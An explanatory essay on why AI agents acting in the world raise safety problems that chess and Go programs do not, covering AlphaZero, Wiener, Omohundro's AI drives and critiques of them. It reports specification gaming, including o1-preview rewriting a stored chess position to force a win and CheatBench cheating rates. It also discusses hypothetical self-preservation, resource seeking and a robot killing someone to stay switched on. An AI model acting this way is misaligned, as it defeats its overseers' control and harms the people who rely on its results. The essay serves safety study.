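# Why AI agents that act in the real world pose safety problems that game-playing programs do not

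## Game-playing programs, agents in the world, and the argument in outline

An AI agent is a computer system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. A chess program fits that description, and so does a program that reads a company's email, writes replies and pays invoices. But the chess program's moves change only a position on a board, which is reset after the game, while the email program can spend the company's money. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, argue that this difference creates risks that game-playing programs never posed, and that these risks grow as agents become more capable.

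The argument uses a few concepts, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Nearly all of these concepts appear in their simplest form in AlphaZero, a program that the London company DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

### How AlphaZero works

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that started with the exact rules of each game and almost nothing else. It had no opening theory, records of human games or table of piece values. The rules also determined what the program could do. It encodes a chess move as one of 64 squares to pick up a piece from and one of 73 ways to move it, for a total of 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 moves. Of the 73 ways, 56 are slides (eight directions, up to seven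 squares each), eight are knight's jumps, and nine are pawn promotions to a rook, bishop or knight. Most of the encoded moves are illegal in any given position, and the program sets their probability to zero before it chooses among the rest. Go has 362 encoded moves, one for each of the 19 × 19 points plus the option to pass, and shogi has 11,259.

A neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable parameters, takes in the position and outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and a number, *v*, that estimates how the game will end. The program then searches ahead from the current position. During training, it followed 800 lines of play before each move it played, favouring moves that the network rated as likely and promising and that it had seldom tried in earlier lines. Because the program has the exact rules, it can compute the position at the end of each line without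 error. It tends to play the moves that it searched most often.

When a game ends, the rules supply the result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network mispredicted the result. The second is large when its move probabilities *p* differ from π, the frequencies with which the search visited each move, so reducing it gradually teaches the network what the search found. The third keeps the parameters small. Then the pieces return to their starting squares and the program plays itself again. In the 2017 training run it played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or roughly 1,400 a second, and 24 million games of shogi in twelve hours. Every decisive game included a loss, but losing had no consequence beyond the computing time used.

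The resulting program won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, which had won the 2016 championship for chess programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported these results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018.

### The vocabulary of agents

In this example, AlphaZero is the agent. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts" and counts thermostats and nations among the examples, so calling something an agent doesn't imply that it is conscious. Neither does using "goal" and "seek", which here describe the outcomes that a system's choices tend towards. The *environment* is everything the agent can affect and get information from. For AlphaZero, this is a board position and an opponent. The *action space* is the set of actions available to the agent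 at a given moment. In chess, these are whichever of the 4,672 encoded moves are legal. An *episode* is a single run of the task, here one game, after which the environment resets.

The *objective* is the measure used to score the agent's results, in training or in use. AlphaZero's objective is *z*, which leaves nothing out, because someone who wants a program that wins at chess wants exactly what *z* measures. A *proxy objective* is a measurable stand-in for what people want that leaves out some of what they care about. Chess programs can use proxies too. Stockfish, at the time of those matches, judged positions partly by the pieces each side had left. A program that judged positions only by that count would keep capturing pawns even when doing so allowed checkmate. But the mistake would show at the end of the game, when the proxy could be checked against the true result.

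Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, had no such built-in check. Its objective was to engage people. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos says that the best way to maximise engagement turned out to be racist insults. People had to notice the insults, and Microsoft took Tay offline within a day.

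An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions. Programmers often set it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps away then counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. AlphaZero needs no discount because it considers nothing beyond the end of the game. Some games of chess and shogi can run very long, so Silver and colleagues set a maximum length and scored any game that exceeded it as a draw.

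A *simulator* is a program that reproduces an environment so that an agent can practise without real consequences. A program that follows the rules of chess simulates the game perfectly. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results came in "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulator for a robot arm can reproduce the basic physics but miss the details of touching a surface, so a robot that has to screw a cap onto a bottle needs some practice on real bottles.

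The last term is *instrumental goal*, meaning something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any further aim, such as money, access or staying switched on. It matters to the agent only as long as it serves the objective. The closest equivalent in chess is material, since extra pieces help with nearly every plan. AlphaZero had no built-in rule that pieces are valuable, and Silver and colleagues observe that in several games against Stockfish it sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage.

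### Closed and open environments

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, and Russell gives 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. No computer will ever visit them all, yet they all follow from a page or two of rules, and nothing outside the rules can happen on the board. An environment is *closed* if its designers know all its rules, possible actions and possible effects, and these end at a known boundary. Even a very large environment can be closed, as these games are. An environment is *open* if nobody can fully list its possible actions and effects, as with the internet or a workplace.

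*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) draws much the same distinction between closed simulations, in which every variable is known and controlled, and open worlds, which contain things absent from the agent's training. These may be new objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals or events. A chess program never encounters a new kind of piece, even though it constantly encounters new positions.

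One of their cases is an underwater robot whose planning software was developed in a simulator. In the simulator, a change in the sensor readings always meant a real change in the robot's situation. In the sea, noise alone changes the readings. Software that treats every change as real will keep reporting discrepancies and replanning, and the robot may freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its users. The developers had to add logic that simplified the sensor data before the planner used it, and the robot then worked in open water.

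Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, compares AlphaZero with a robot looking for an office in an unfamiliar building. AlphaZero can compute exactly what the board will look like after its own move and after any reply. The robot cannot predict the results of its actions this way, and at every instant it has a nearly infinite set of actions to choose from. Stein and his colleagues simplified the problem by having a simulated robot choose among the boundaries between mapped and unmapped space, using a learned estimate of the chance that each one led to the destination. It reached its goal much faster than a robot that treated unknown space as empty. Stein says the scheme would be useless for washing the dishes, so an open environment can be simplified this way only for a particular purpose.

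A system can be closed in some respects and not in others. The table below compares four systems on six of these respects, and some of the entries are matters of judgement. The poker program is one like Libratus, which finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in January 2017, according to Quanta Magazine. The language-model agent is a program that uses a model trained on text to decide what to do, and can browse websites, send messages and run code.

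| Feature | AlphaZero | Poker program in an arranged match | Driverless car on public roads | Language-model agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Yes | Yes, though some cards are hidden | In part: physics and traffic law, but not what other people will do | No |
| Listed actions | Yes: 4,672 encoded moves in chess | Yes: the legal bets | The controls, yes; their effects, no | The tools, yes; what it can bring about with them, no |
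| Complete objective | Yes: win, draw or loss | Yes: money won | No | No |
| Switch and score out of reach | Yes | Yes | Largely: steering and braking do not reach them | Only if its operators make it so |
| Fixed end | Yes | Yes | Each trip ends; its effects may not | Only if its operators set one |
| Free reset | Yes | Yes, in practice games | Only in a simulator | Only in a simulator |

Poker belongs with chess here. Hidden cards make it harder, but a program can still work through every hand the opponent might hold. A self-driving car has fewer controls than a chess player has moves, but nobody can list the effects of using them on a street with children, cyclists and a bird flying at the camera. The car's objective is no easier to write down. Quanta Magazine describes it as delivering the passenger promptly, obeying all laws, and weighing the value of human life "appropriately", and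 most of the difficulty is in specifying what "appropriately" means.

Serious work can also take place in a closed environment, so the table does not contrast games with serious work. Since 2008, for example, people have worked out how proteins fold by playing Foldit, an online game that scores the structures they submit for stability and feasibility. A program that only submitted structures to such a scorer would act in a closed environment, even if its results were valuable to medicine. The same is true of a car's software while it drives in a simulator.

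A poker program that plays strangers for real money is hard to classify. The cards, bets and rules are the same as in an arranged match, but starting a new hand does not return the rent money a stranger has lost. The objective is also doubtful, since the owner may not want the program to win money from someone in ruin or on a site that bans such programs. The environment is probably best described as open in its effects, while the action space remains closed. As long as the program can only bet or fold, it does harm only through the money on the table. If it also had a chat window and could move funds between accounts, very little of the closed game would remain. The classification depends on how far the program's actions and their effects extend, not on whether the activity is called a game.

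### Norbert Wiener's essay of 1960

The argument from game-playing machines to machines that act in the world is older than any of these systems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He discussed IBM's draughts-playing machines in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the version *Science* printed the following May, explains how they learned. A simple machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine periodically reviews the record of past games and works out which weights would have best fitted the won games. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, the draughts machines could beat the people who had programmed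 them. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers, even though the makers supplied every factor the machines weigh.

Wiener then considers a learning machine that has to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably leave humanity "already wiped out", so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for victory in the war game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. In today's terms, this is an agent that trains in a simulator on a proxy objective and then acts in an open environment.

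Wiener adds that people in charge of a fast machine may have a switch to turn it off but not know in time that they should use it. He compares them to a patient with ataxia, who may have sound muscles and nerves but still fall over because no signal tells him where his limbs are. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible may bankrupt its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concludes that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

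Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a draughts program that learned, replied in September of the same year. Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes* reprints the best-known passage of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Samuel (1981) held the same view in comments on another of Wiener's papers, calling the fears "largely unjustified" and complaining of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He did grant that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had failed to see how hard it would be to connect computers to the real world.

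Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their tone suggests. Wiener's war machine has no will either; it carries out rules for victory that somebody wrote. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", which follow from the programmer's instructions without appearing in them, are close to what researchers now call instrumental goals. The two men's remaining disagreement is over whether the programmer can foresee the consequences of the instructions once the machine acts outside a game.

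### The argument in six steps

Later writers extended Wiener's case. Russell argues that giving machines fixed objectives works on a simulated Go board but breaks down in the real world, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that resists attempts to switch it off. The argument that grew out of this work has six steps. As an example, suppose the owner of a small online shop gives a language-model agent an email account, a payment card and control of the shop's computers, and tells it to increase sales over the coming year.

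1. *A capable agent's goal can concern the world.* The shop's agent works towards more sales, which is a fact about customers and money, where AlphaZero works towards a position on a simulated board.
2. *Nobody can list the agent's options there.* The owner can list the tools. What the agent could do by writing to suppliers, customers, rivals and journalists is another matter.
3. *The agent's objective leaves things out.* The owner also wants to stay within the law, keep the shop's good name and make a profit, and the sales figure measures none of this.
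4. *The agent's switch and its score are within its reach.* The agent runs on computers that its own commands can affect, and the sales figure is an entry in a database that it can edit.
5. *Long pursuit of a goal gives the agent reasons to gain resources and avoid interruption.* Over a year, more money, wider access and continued operation would all help to raise sales, as they would help with almost any other aim.
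6. *Mistakes persist, and nobody can fully rehearse them.* A message stays sent, and no simulator contains the shop's actual customers.

The conclusion is that the failures of such an agent can be larger, and harder to correct, than any failure on a board.

The word "can" in the conclusion is deliberate, because the argument is only that a kind of failure is possible, and how often it will happen remains open. The argument also doesn't need all six steps to hold. The incomplete objective explains why an agent might pursue an outcome its owner does not want. The unlisted options and the reachable switch concern the means it would have to do so, and the long horizon concerns its reasons to avoid being stopped. Even if the switch turned out to be safely out of reach, the shop's agent could still send a ruinous email to every customer on the list. The exception is the fifth step, which depends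 on the others. An agent with no goal in the world would have nothing to gain from money, and one with no means of affecting its own operation could not prevent an interruption.

Several steps also describe choices people make. Operators decide how long an agent runs, which accounts it can use and whether it can write to the database that holds its score. The agent's ability also matters throughout the argument. A weak agent given the shop owner's instruction will overlook most of the options in the second step and is unlikely to work out the reasons in the fifth, while a more able agent will miss fewer of them.

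## Whether a goal of winning can reach beyond the game

The argument starts from the claim that a capable agent's goal can concern the world. This is hard to dispute for the shop's agent, since sales take place in the world. Winning at chess is a harder case, because everything that decides a game is on the board. If a system with that goal could have reasons to act on plugs, files or people, then a system with almost any goal could. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with this example, and researchers still disagree about whether it works.

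### Omohundro's chess robot

The paper predicts that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These behaviours would follow from the goal of playing chess and the way the robot chooses its actions, without anyone programming them in.

The transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), defines an intelligent system as one that takes whichever actions in the world are most likely to accomplish its goal. It makes no difference to him whether the system is a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he gives the robot a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes, that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. A rational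 robot picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the robot takes action *a*, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

Suppose that a roboticist is about to unplug the robot, which would otherwise win 1,000 more games. If the robot does nothing, it can expect to win none of them. If it tries to block his way to the socket, with a 10 per cent chance of success, it can expect to win 100. It therefore tries, even without any fear of death. Omohundro argues that if the robot predicts that the roboticist will persist, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

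He derives the other drives in the same way. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get more of both, even by robbing a bank if that works best. If its data exist in only one place, a single accident could end its chess, so it has a reason to store copies elsewhere. It also has a reason to protect its goal. If someone changed the goal to include draughts, the robot would play less chess, which is worse by its current goal. The robot has to find a better search algorithm only once, and the algorithm helps in every later game, so it should improve itself early. But a careless rewrite might alter the goal, so it should study its design closely before it changes anything.

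Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. He allows some exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to add someone's products to its goals, and a system in a conflict might adopt a taste for retaliation and reveal it to deter its opponent. He acknowledges in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) that some goals, such as turning oneself off, don't produce the drives. He also welcomes a formal model of the drives by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares.

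Omohundro bases his expectation that real systems will calculate this way on a theorem in economics that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. An agent that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility can waste resources. For example, one that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. A system that could rewrite itself would repair such flaws.

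But the theorem only requires an agent's preferences to be consistent, whatever they are about. An agent could satisfy it with preferences over chess positions alone, and would then have no reason to care whether it was unplugged. Omohundro's example depends mostly on his assumption that the robot chooses among "actions in the world", and his critics deny that a chess program does so.

### A goal defined inside the game

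*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that chess programs have no goals. People define the search space, which is the set of possibilities a program looks through, and write the procedure for searching it, so the goal of winning is theirs. The post grants that it can be useful to talk as if programs had goals. Its main point is that even then, the goal has meaning only relative to the search space, and a step outside that space is "impossible by definition". With unlimited computing power, a chess program would only search more chess, because nothing in its search space represents a plug or a bank.

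The post's author anticipates the reply that a program's search space might extend beyond chess, and says this begs the question. The author writes that people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

This concession removes most of the disagreement, because Omohundro wrote about robots that act in the world, such as the drone. The Utrecht post is right about programs like AlphaZero, and Omohundro invited the criticism when he told his audience in 2008 that his conclusions covered almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those at the conference. But stepping outside the search space is impossible by definition only if someone has defined that space. The post's author doubts that a fully general search space makes sense, because it would have to be infinite along so many dimensions. The makers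 of language models did not have to define one. They gave the models text to learn from and tools to use, and a short typed command can set off almost anything a computer can do.

### Many goals that fit the same moves

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. It responds to *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The post's author thinks the essay, like much other writing on AI risk, is wrong to describe chess programs as trying to win. Someone trying to win might protest at an illegal move, set traps for weaker players or look for more games. A chess program does none of these things, no matter how large its network is or how long it is trained.

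The author's main argument compares four possible goals for a chess system: to reach checkmate on the board, to have the record show a win, to win as many games as possible over the next ten years, and to play whatever move the search rates highest. In an ordinary chess position, all four lead to more or less the same move. They differ only off the board, for example when the system gets a chance to edit the record. Training that contains only chess positions therefore cannot favour one of these goals over another based on results. The author adds that such training would work against the wider goals, because any part of the network that modelled the outside world would take capacity away from chess.

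This argument is strong for programs that train only on a board. How far it applies to other systems depends on what their training contains. If a system is trained in a setting where changing the record earns a reward, training will favour goals that include changing the record. A commenter in the thread notes that there is already a huge market in virtual environments for reinforcement learning. These environments are much simpler than the real world, and nobody knows how realistic they would have to be to produce a given ability.

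A MIRI researcher who had worked on *The Problem* replied that they had never heard anyone claim that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous. The essay used chess to show that machines can beat people at a cognitive task and can pursue a single goal over many moves. In the researcher's view, chess systems are safe "because they're not very general", not because they lack goals. Someone could generate every output of a chess program in advance and check whether any was liable to kill people, but nobody can do this for a general system.

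The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. The author thought a language model trained on chess might become good at it without acquiring any preference for it. AlphaZero is narrow in both training and outputs, so its example does not show which matters more. The number of outputs does seem to be the wrong measure, though, since a driverless car has few controls and nobody can list their effects.

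The post's author and the researcher disagree partly about what "goal" means. The author calls a system goal-oriented if a simple description such as "trying to win" predicts what it does everywhere, including outside the game. The researcher requires only that the system pursue an end within its own domain. AlphaZero therefore has a goal of winning by the researcher's definition but not by the author's, though both expect it to do nothing about being unplugged.

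### What must hold before a goal reaches the world

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses definitions that avoid this dispute. Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The system only has to come close enough to this that we can predict its behaviour by describing it this way. AlphaZero and various self-driving cars qualify, but thermostats and balls rolling downhill don't. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies, because its strategies are complex but may not involve anything like explicit foresight.

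A planner may also have *strategic awareness*, which means that the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, is not strategically aware, because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars aren't either, though he says he has not looked into it closely.

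These definitions help show what Omohundro's calculation assumes. To compare blocking the roboticist with doing nothing, the robot has to know that it runs on electricity and that a person can cut the supply. It also needs some action that affects the person or the socket, and its planning has to take into account how an effect on the socket changes the number of games it will win. A goal of winning can lead a system beyond the board only if the system knows about the wider world, can act in it, and uses that knowledge to choose among its actions.

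A system can have some of these properties without the others. Carlsmith observes that a language model may contain a sophisticated picture of the world, but is strategically aware only if it uses that picture to make plans. He also allows that a system that can only answer questions may be a planner. He chose strategic awareness, a high standard, because his subject is AI that might take power from people. A system needs much less knowledge to take smaller actions outside the game. To tamper with a computer game, for example, it only needs to know that a file stores the position.

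Even with all three in place, an agent's behavior depends on exactly what its goal refers to. Omohundro points out that a chess robot would have an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function were to make the number in that register as large as possible, it could raise the number without playing chess. If the function referred to games actually won in the world, raising the number would achieve nothing. Only the second function would give the robot a reason to get better at chess, even if its knowledge and body were the same in both cases.

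### AlphaZero, with and without a body

AlphaZero plans, but only about chess. If someone unplugs the computer during a game, the program gets no warning in its input, and no chess move could prevent it. More computing power wouldn't change this. One commenter on the chess bots post cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that AlphaGo had about 8.2 million parameters, and doubts that a network of that size could even hold a complex picture of the world.

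If a robot arm carried out AlphaZero's moves, the combined system would act in the world and could do harm, for instance by closing its gripper on an opponent's finger. But AlphaZero would still choose among chess moves, and the arm's controller would only work out how to carry a piece from one square to another. Neither would have a model in which injuring the opponent leads to a win. Such an injury would be an ordinary industrial accident, and limiting the gripper's force would be a sensible remedy.

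A robot comes closer to Omohundro's example if a single neural network controls everything from the camera to the motors and training rewards it for each recorded win. Training will then strengthen any movement that raises the win rate, whether or not the movement is part of chess. If nudging a piece while the opponent looks away wins games in training, the robot will tend to learn to do it, even without a concept of cheating.

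It is less clear whether the robot would learn to guard its plug. It might, if people sometimes unplugged it during training and it could stop them. Without such episodes, the argument that different goals can fit the same moves applies again, and training gives the robot no reason to treat the plug differently from other objects around it.

The robot would also have to do most of its practice in a simulator, because at ten minutes a game, one physical robot would need more than 800 years to play AlphaZero's 44 million training games. The simulator would include a plug, or an opponent who looks away, only if somebody had programmed it to. Omohundro's robot understands plugs, banks and roboticists, and it would have to learn about them from something other than chess, as language models do from text.

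### A language model asked to win at chess

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, tested language models at chess in early 2025. Bondarenko and colleagues described the experiment in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. *Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The researchers asked each model to win against Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any of them. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them do other things on the computer. They could also reason in a text box that the researchers could read.

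The main figures come from Time, which saw the study before publication. Between 10 January and 13 February, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its trials, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 11 per cent. No other model tried without a hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed prompting, and the newer o1 and o3-mini did not cheat at all. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of its trials.

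In some runs, the agents took their moves from Stockfish, and in others they interfered with the game's files. In one trial, o1-preview was losing when it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position to give itself an overwhelming advantage, and Stockfish resigned.

All three conditions held in that trial. The model had learned from text what a chess engine is and how computers store data, it could issue commands that changed the files, and it connected the change to a win in its written reasoning. None of this required strategic awareness in Carlsmith's full sense. The goal also had a different source from the one discussed in the chess bots post. It came from the prompt, so nobody had to train o1-preview to prefer winning at chess, and the prompt did not restrict the model to winning by moves on the board.

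The prompt's wording seems to have mattered. It told the models to win against a "powerful chess engine". According to The Decoder, which covered an early version of the result, the researchers thought the word "powerful" might be enough to make o1-preview start manipulating files.

The rates are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, told Time that developers often change their models without announcing it, so repeating the tests might give different results. o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary runs, which the researchers left out of the final figures after the rate dropped. R1's figure is probably too low, because heavy demand for the model during the study limited how long it could reason.

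Ladish blames the cheating on large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving difficult problems and so, he says, trains them "to be relentless". That can't be the whole explanation, since o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models and didn't cheat. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, suspects that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. Time could not establish whether the company had fixed only this behaviour or reduced deception more generally.

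In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* (López), Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, calls it "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it solves the task with the moves available. Here, those moves included rewriting the board. López adds that the researchers had not properly instructed the models to keep to legal moves. If the models had ignored such an instruction, it would have been a real failure to follow human intentions.

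This criticism is fair, so the experiment is poor evidence that models disobey rules. But the experiment still supports the claim that a goal of winning can lead a system to act outside the game, because Bergstrom himself counts rewriting the position among the available moves. The missing rule is also realistic, since people who instruct an agent usually leave out the rules they take for granted.

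The experiment offers much less support for the rest of Omohundro's list. The runs that borrowed Stockfish's moves only faintly resemble his drive for resources. Press accounts of the trials describe no model that copied itself or protected its own operation to keep playing, and a model whose task ends with the game would have had little to gain from doing so. Bondarenko and colleagues were also cautious, writing in a passage quoted by Morris that "we are not there yet" about the film scenario in which an AI controls all military and civilian infrastructure.

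### Later tests with newer models

*CheatBench* (2026), a test by the Center for AI Safety, includes thirty hard chess puzzles played against Stockfish and twenty Go positions played against KataGo, a strong Go program. The model always starts from a favourable position, so honest play has a better chance of success than in Palisade's test, where it had almost none. The model can open files and send requests to other programs, but it has no command line or web browser. The instructions describe the opponent as another AI agent and do not explicitly forbid help from an engine. It counts as cheating to ask the opponent's engine for a move, try to reach an outside engine, or write to the game's files.

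Board games are only one of ten categories in the test, and the published cheating rates cover all ten. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), the rates range from 48.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 81.5 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.6. The researchers planted a shortcut in each scenario, so the rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use. The variation between tasks is more informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of certain game tasks and in 100 per cent of some knowledge-work scenarios, such as writing reports. A model that rarely cheats at games may therefore cheat often in other work.

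A small self-published pilot, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, tested the effect of the prompt in September 2026. With no special instructions, GPT-6 Astra used its opponent's chess engine in 3 of 10 runs. In another 10 runs, the prompt included a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that never mentioned engines. The model played all of these without the engine's help and lost every time. If the agreement had made no difference, all three cheating runs would still have fallen in the group without it about one time in ten by chance. echohive also cites a published study with a different set-up in which 18 of 20 agents used the engine, so the rate without an agreement depends heavily on how the test is built.

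An agent can also do more than choose moves without causing harm. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played against Stockfish set to skill level 8 on a scale from 0 to 20, and could write tools and save them in a library for later use. In an early game, it chose each move itself, gave away a pawn and lost. It then wrote a chess engine, which chose every move in a later game and delivered checkmate on move 42. This resembles the self-improvement on Omohundro's list, since the model found a better way to search for chess moves and used it from then on. Writing the engine required the same kind of knowledge and access that o1-preview had used to alter the board, so a designer who removed these to prevent the cheating would also prevent the model from building the engine.

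## Why an agent's options in the world cannot be listed in advance

In Palisade's chess experiment, o1-preview had a command line for entering its moves, but also used it to rewrite the board. The researchers could list the tool but not everything the model could do with it, because that depended on everything else on the computer. The second step of the argument is that the same is true of any agent that acts in the world.

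### Rich domains and chess in a room

AI safety researchers call a domain *rich* if its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search through and find all the best ones, and if people cannot easily use what they know about how the domain works to set firm limits on what can happen. Richness depends on the intelligence of whoever is judging, so a game may be rich for a small child but not for an adult.

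Noughts and crosses, treated as pure logic, meets neither condition. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and a computer can check them all in moments. Chess, treated the same way, is far too large to search completely, but its rules still set firm limits. A bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, and no sequence of moves gives a player a second king.

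These limits disappear when two people play the same game across a table and one of them cares only about winning. She can choose an unsound move that this particular opponent tends to misjudge. She can hum until he loses concentration, offer him sweets, or promise to let him win next week. She can drug his coffee, shoot him, or move a rook while he looks away. She can also bribe the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that her opponent appears to have cheated. Each of these options relies on something that the rules of chess leave out, such as the opponent's body and temper, the loose wooden pieces, or the referee's control over the official result.

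This list has no natural end. If the player wanted to win only for the prize money, she might get the money some other way and skip the game. Tournament organisers forbid the tricks they know about and rely on an arbiter to deal with the rest.

Even an expert on the equipment in the room could miss some of an agent's options. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, once had to build a clock circuit out of transistors. It produced a circuit that acted as a radio and picked up a signal from nearby equipment. The engineers knew how transistors behave, but they had neither expected a radio nor ruled one out.

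A rough scale of richness runs from noughts and crosses, chess and Go as pure logic, through noughts and crosses played in a room, the human brain and the internet, to the physical world as a whole. Noughts and crosses in a room ranks above Go, even though its board has nine squares to Go's 361 points, because a player in a room can bribe the opponent, an option that the rules of Go don't include. The brain ranks higher still because nobody can list everything that might change a person's mind, and the internet ranks above the brain because it connects billions of people to one another and to machines.

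### The number of options and the reach of their effects

The scale therefore doesn't rank domains by size. The number of options an agent has is easy to confuse with how far their effects reach, and people often cite large numbers in this argument as if they were enough to settle it.

Go players can make more sequences of moves than a language-model agent can write short commands. Ignoring captures, they can make the first 200 moves of a game in 361 × 360 × … × 162 ways, or about 10⁴⁸¹. The agent writes its commands in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a command of 100 tokens can take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Go has only about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, but comparing that figure with the number of commands would set single positions against whole sequences of tokens. Nobody considers Go programs dangerous because of how many sequences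 of moves are possible, so the number of possible commands does not by itself show that an agent is harder to control.

Every one of those sequences of moves only puts stones on a board, whereas some of the 10⁴⁷⁰ commands delete a company's files or move its money. Most of the commands are gibberish and do nothing, but a harmful one can be much shorter than 100 tokens. Wiener's war machine has only two options, to push the button or not to push it, and one of them could destroy a country. The number of options an agent has therefore doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

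The number of options matters mainly when someone tries to check them. As the MIRI researcher noted, people could do this for a chess program. They wouldn't need to read AlphaZero's encoded moves one at a time, because every move changes only a stored position. The effects of Wiener's machine aren't limited in this way, but it has only one button, which a guard could watch. A general agent is harder to check than either, because its commands have no such limit on their effects and there are too many of them to read.

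Even with unlimited time, a reader could not judge a command from its text alone, because its effect also depends on the circumstances in which it is carried out. The same instruction to delete everything in a folder might clear out old drafts on one computer and destroy the only copy of the accounts on another. To judge that instruction, the reader would have to know what the folder contained when the agent acted. To judge an email, they would have to know who would receive it and what the recipients would do next.

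### Harm from a series of permitted steps

Suppose the owner of the online shop lets the agent export customer records for analysis, save files in a shared folder, and send suppliers a link to that folder so that they can check stock levels. Each permission is sensible. On Monday the agent exports the customers' names and addresses. On Tuesday it saves the spreadsheet in the shared folder. On Wednesday it emails the suppliers the link, and they can now read every customer's address. A supervisor who approved each step separately would have seen nothing wrong, because Wednesday's email is harmful only because of the file the agent saved on Tuesday.

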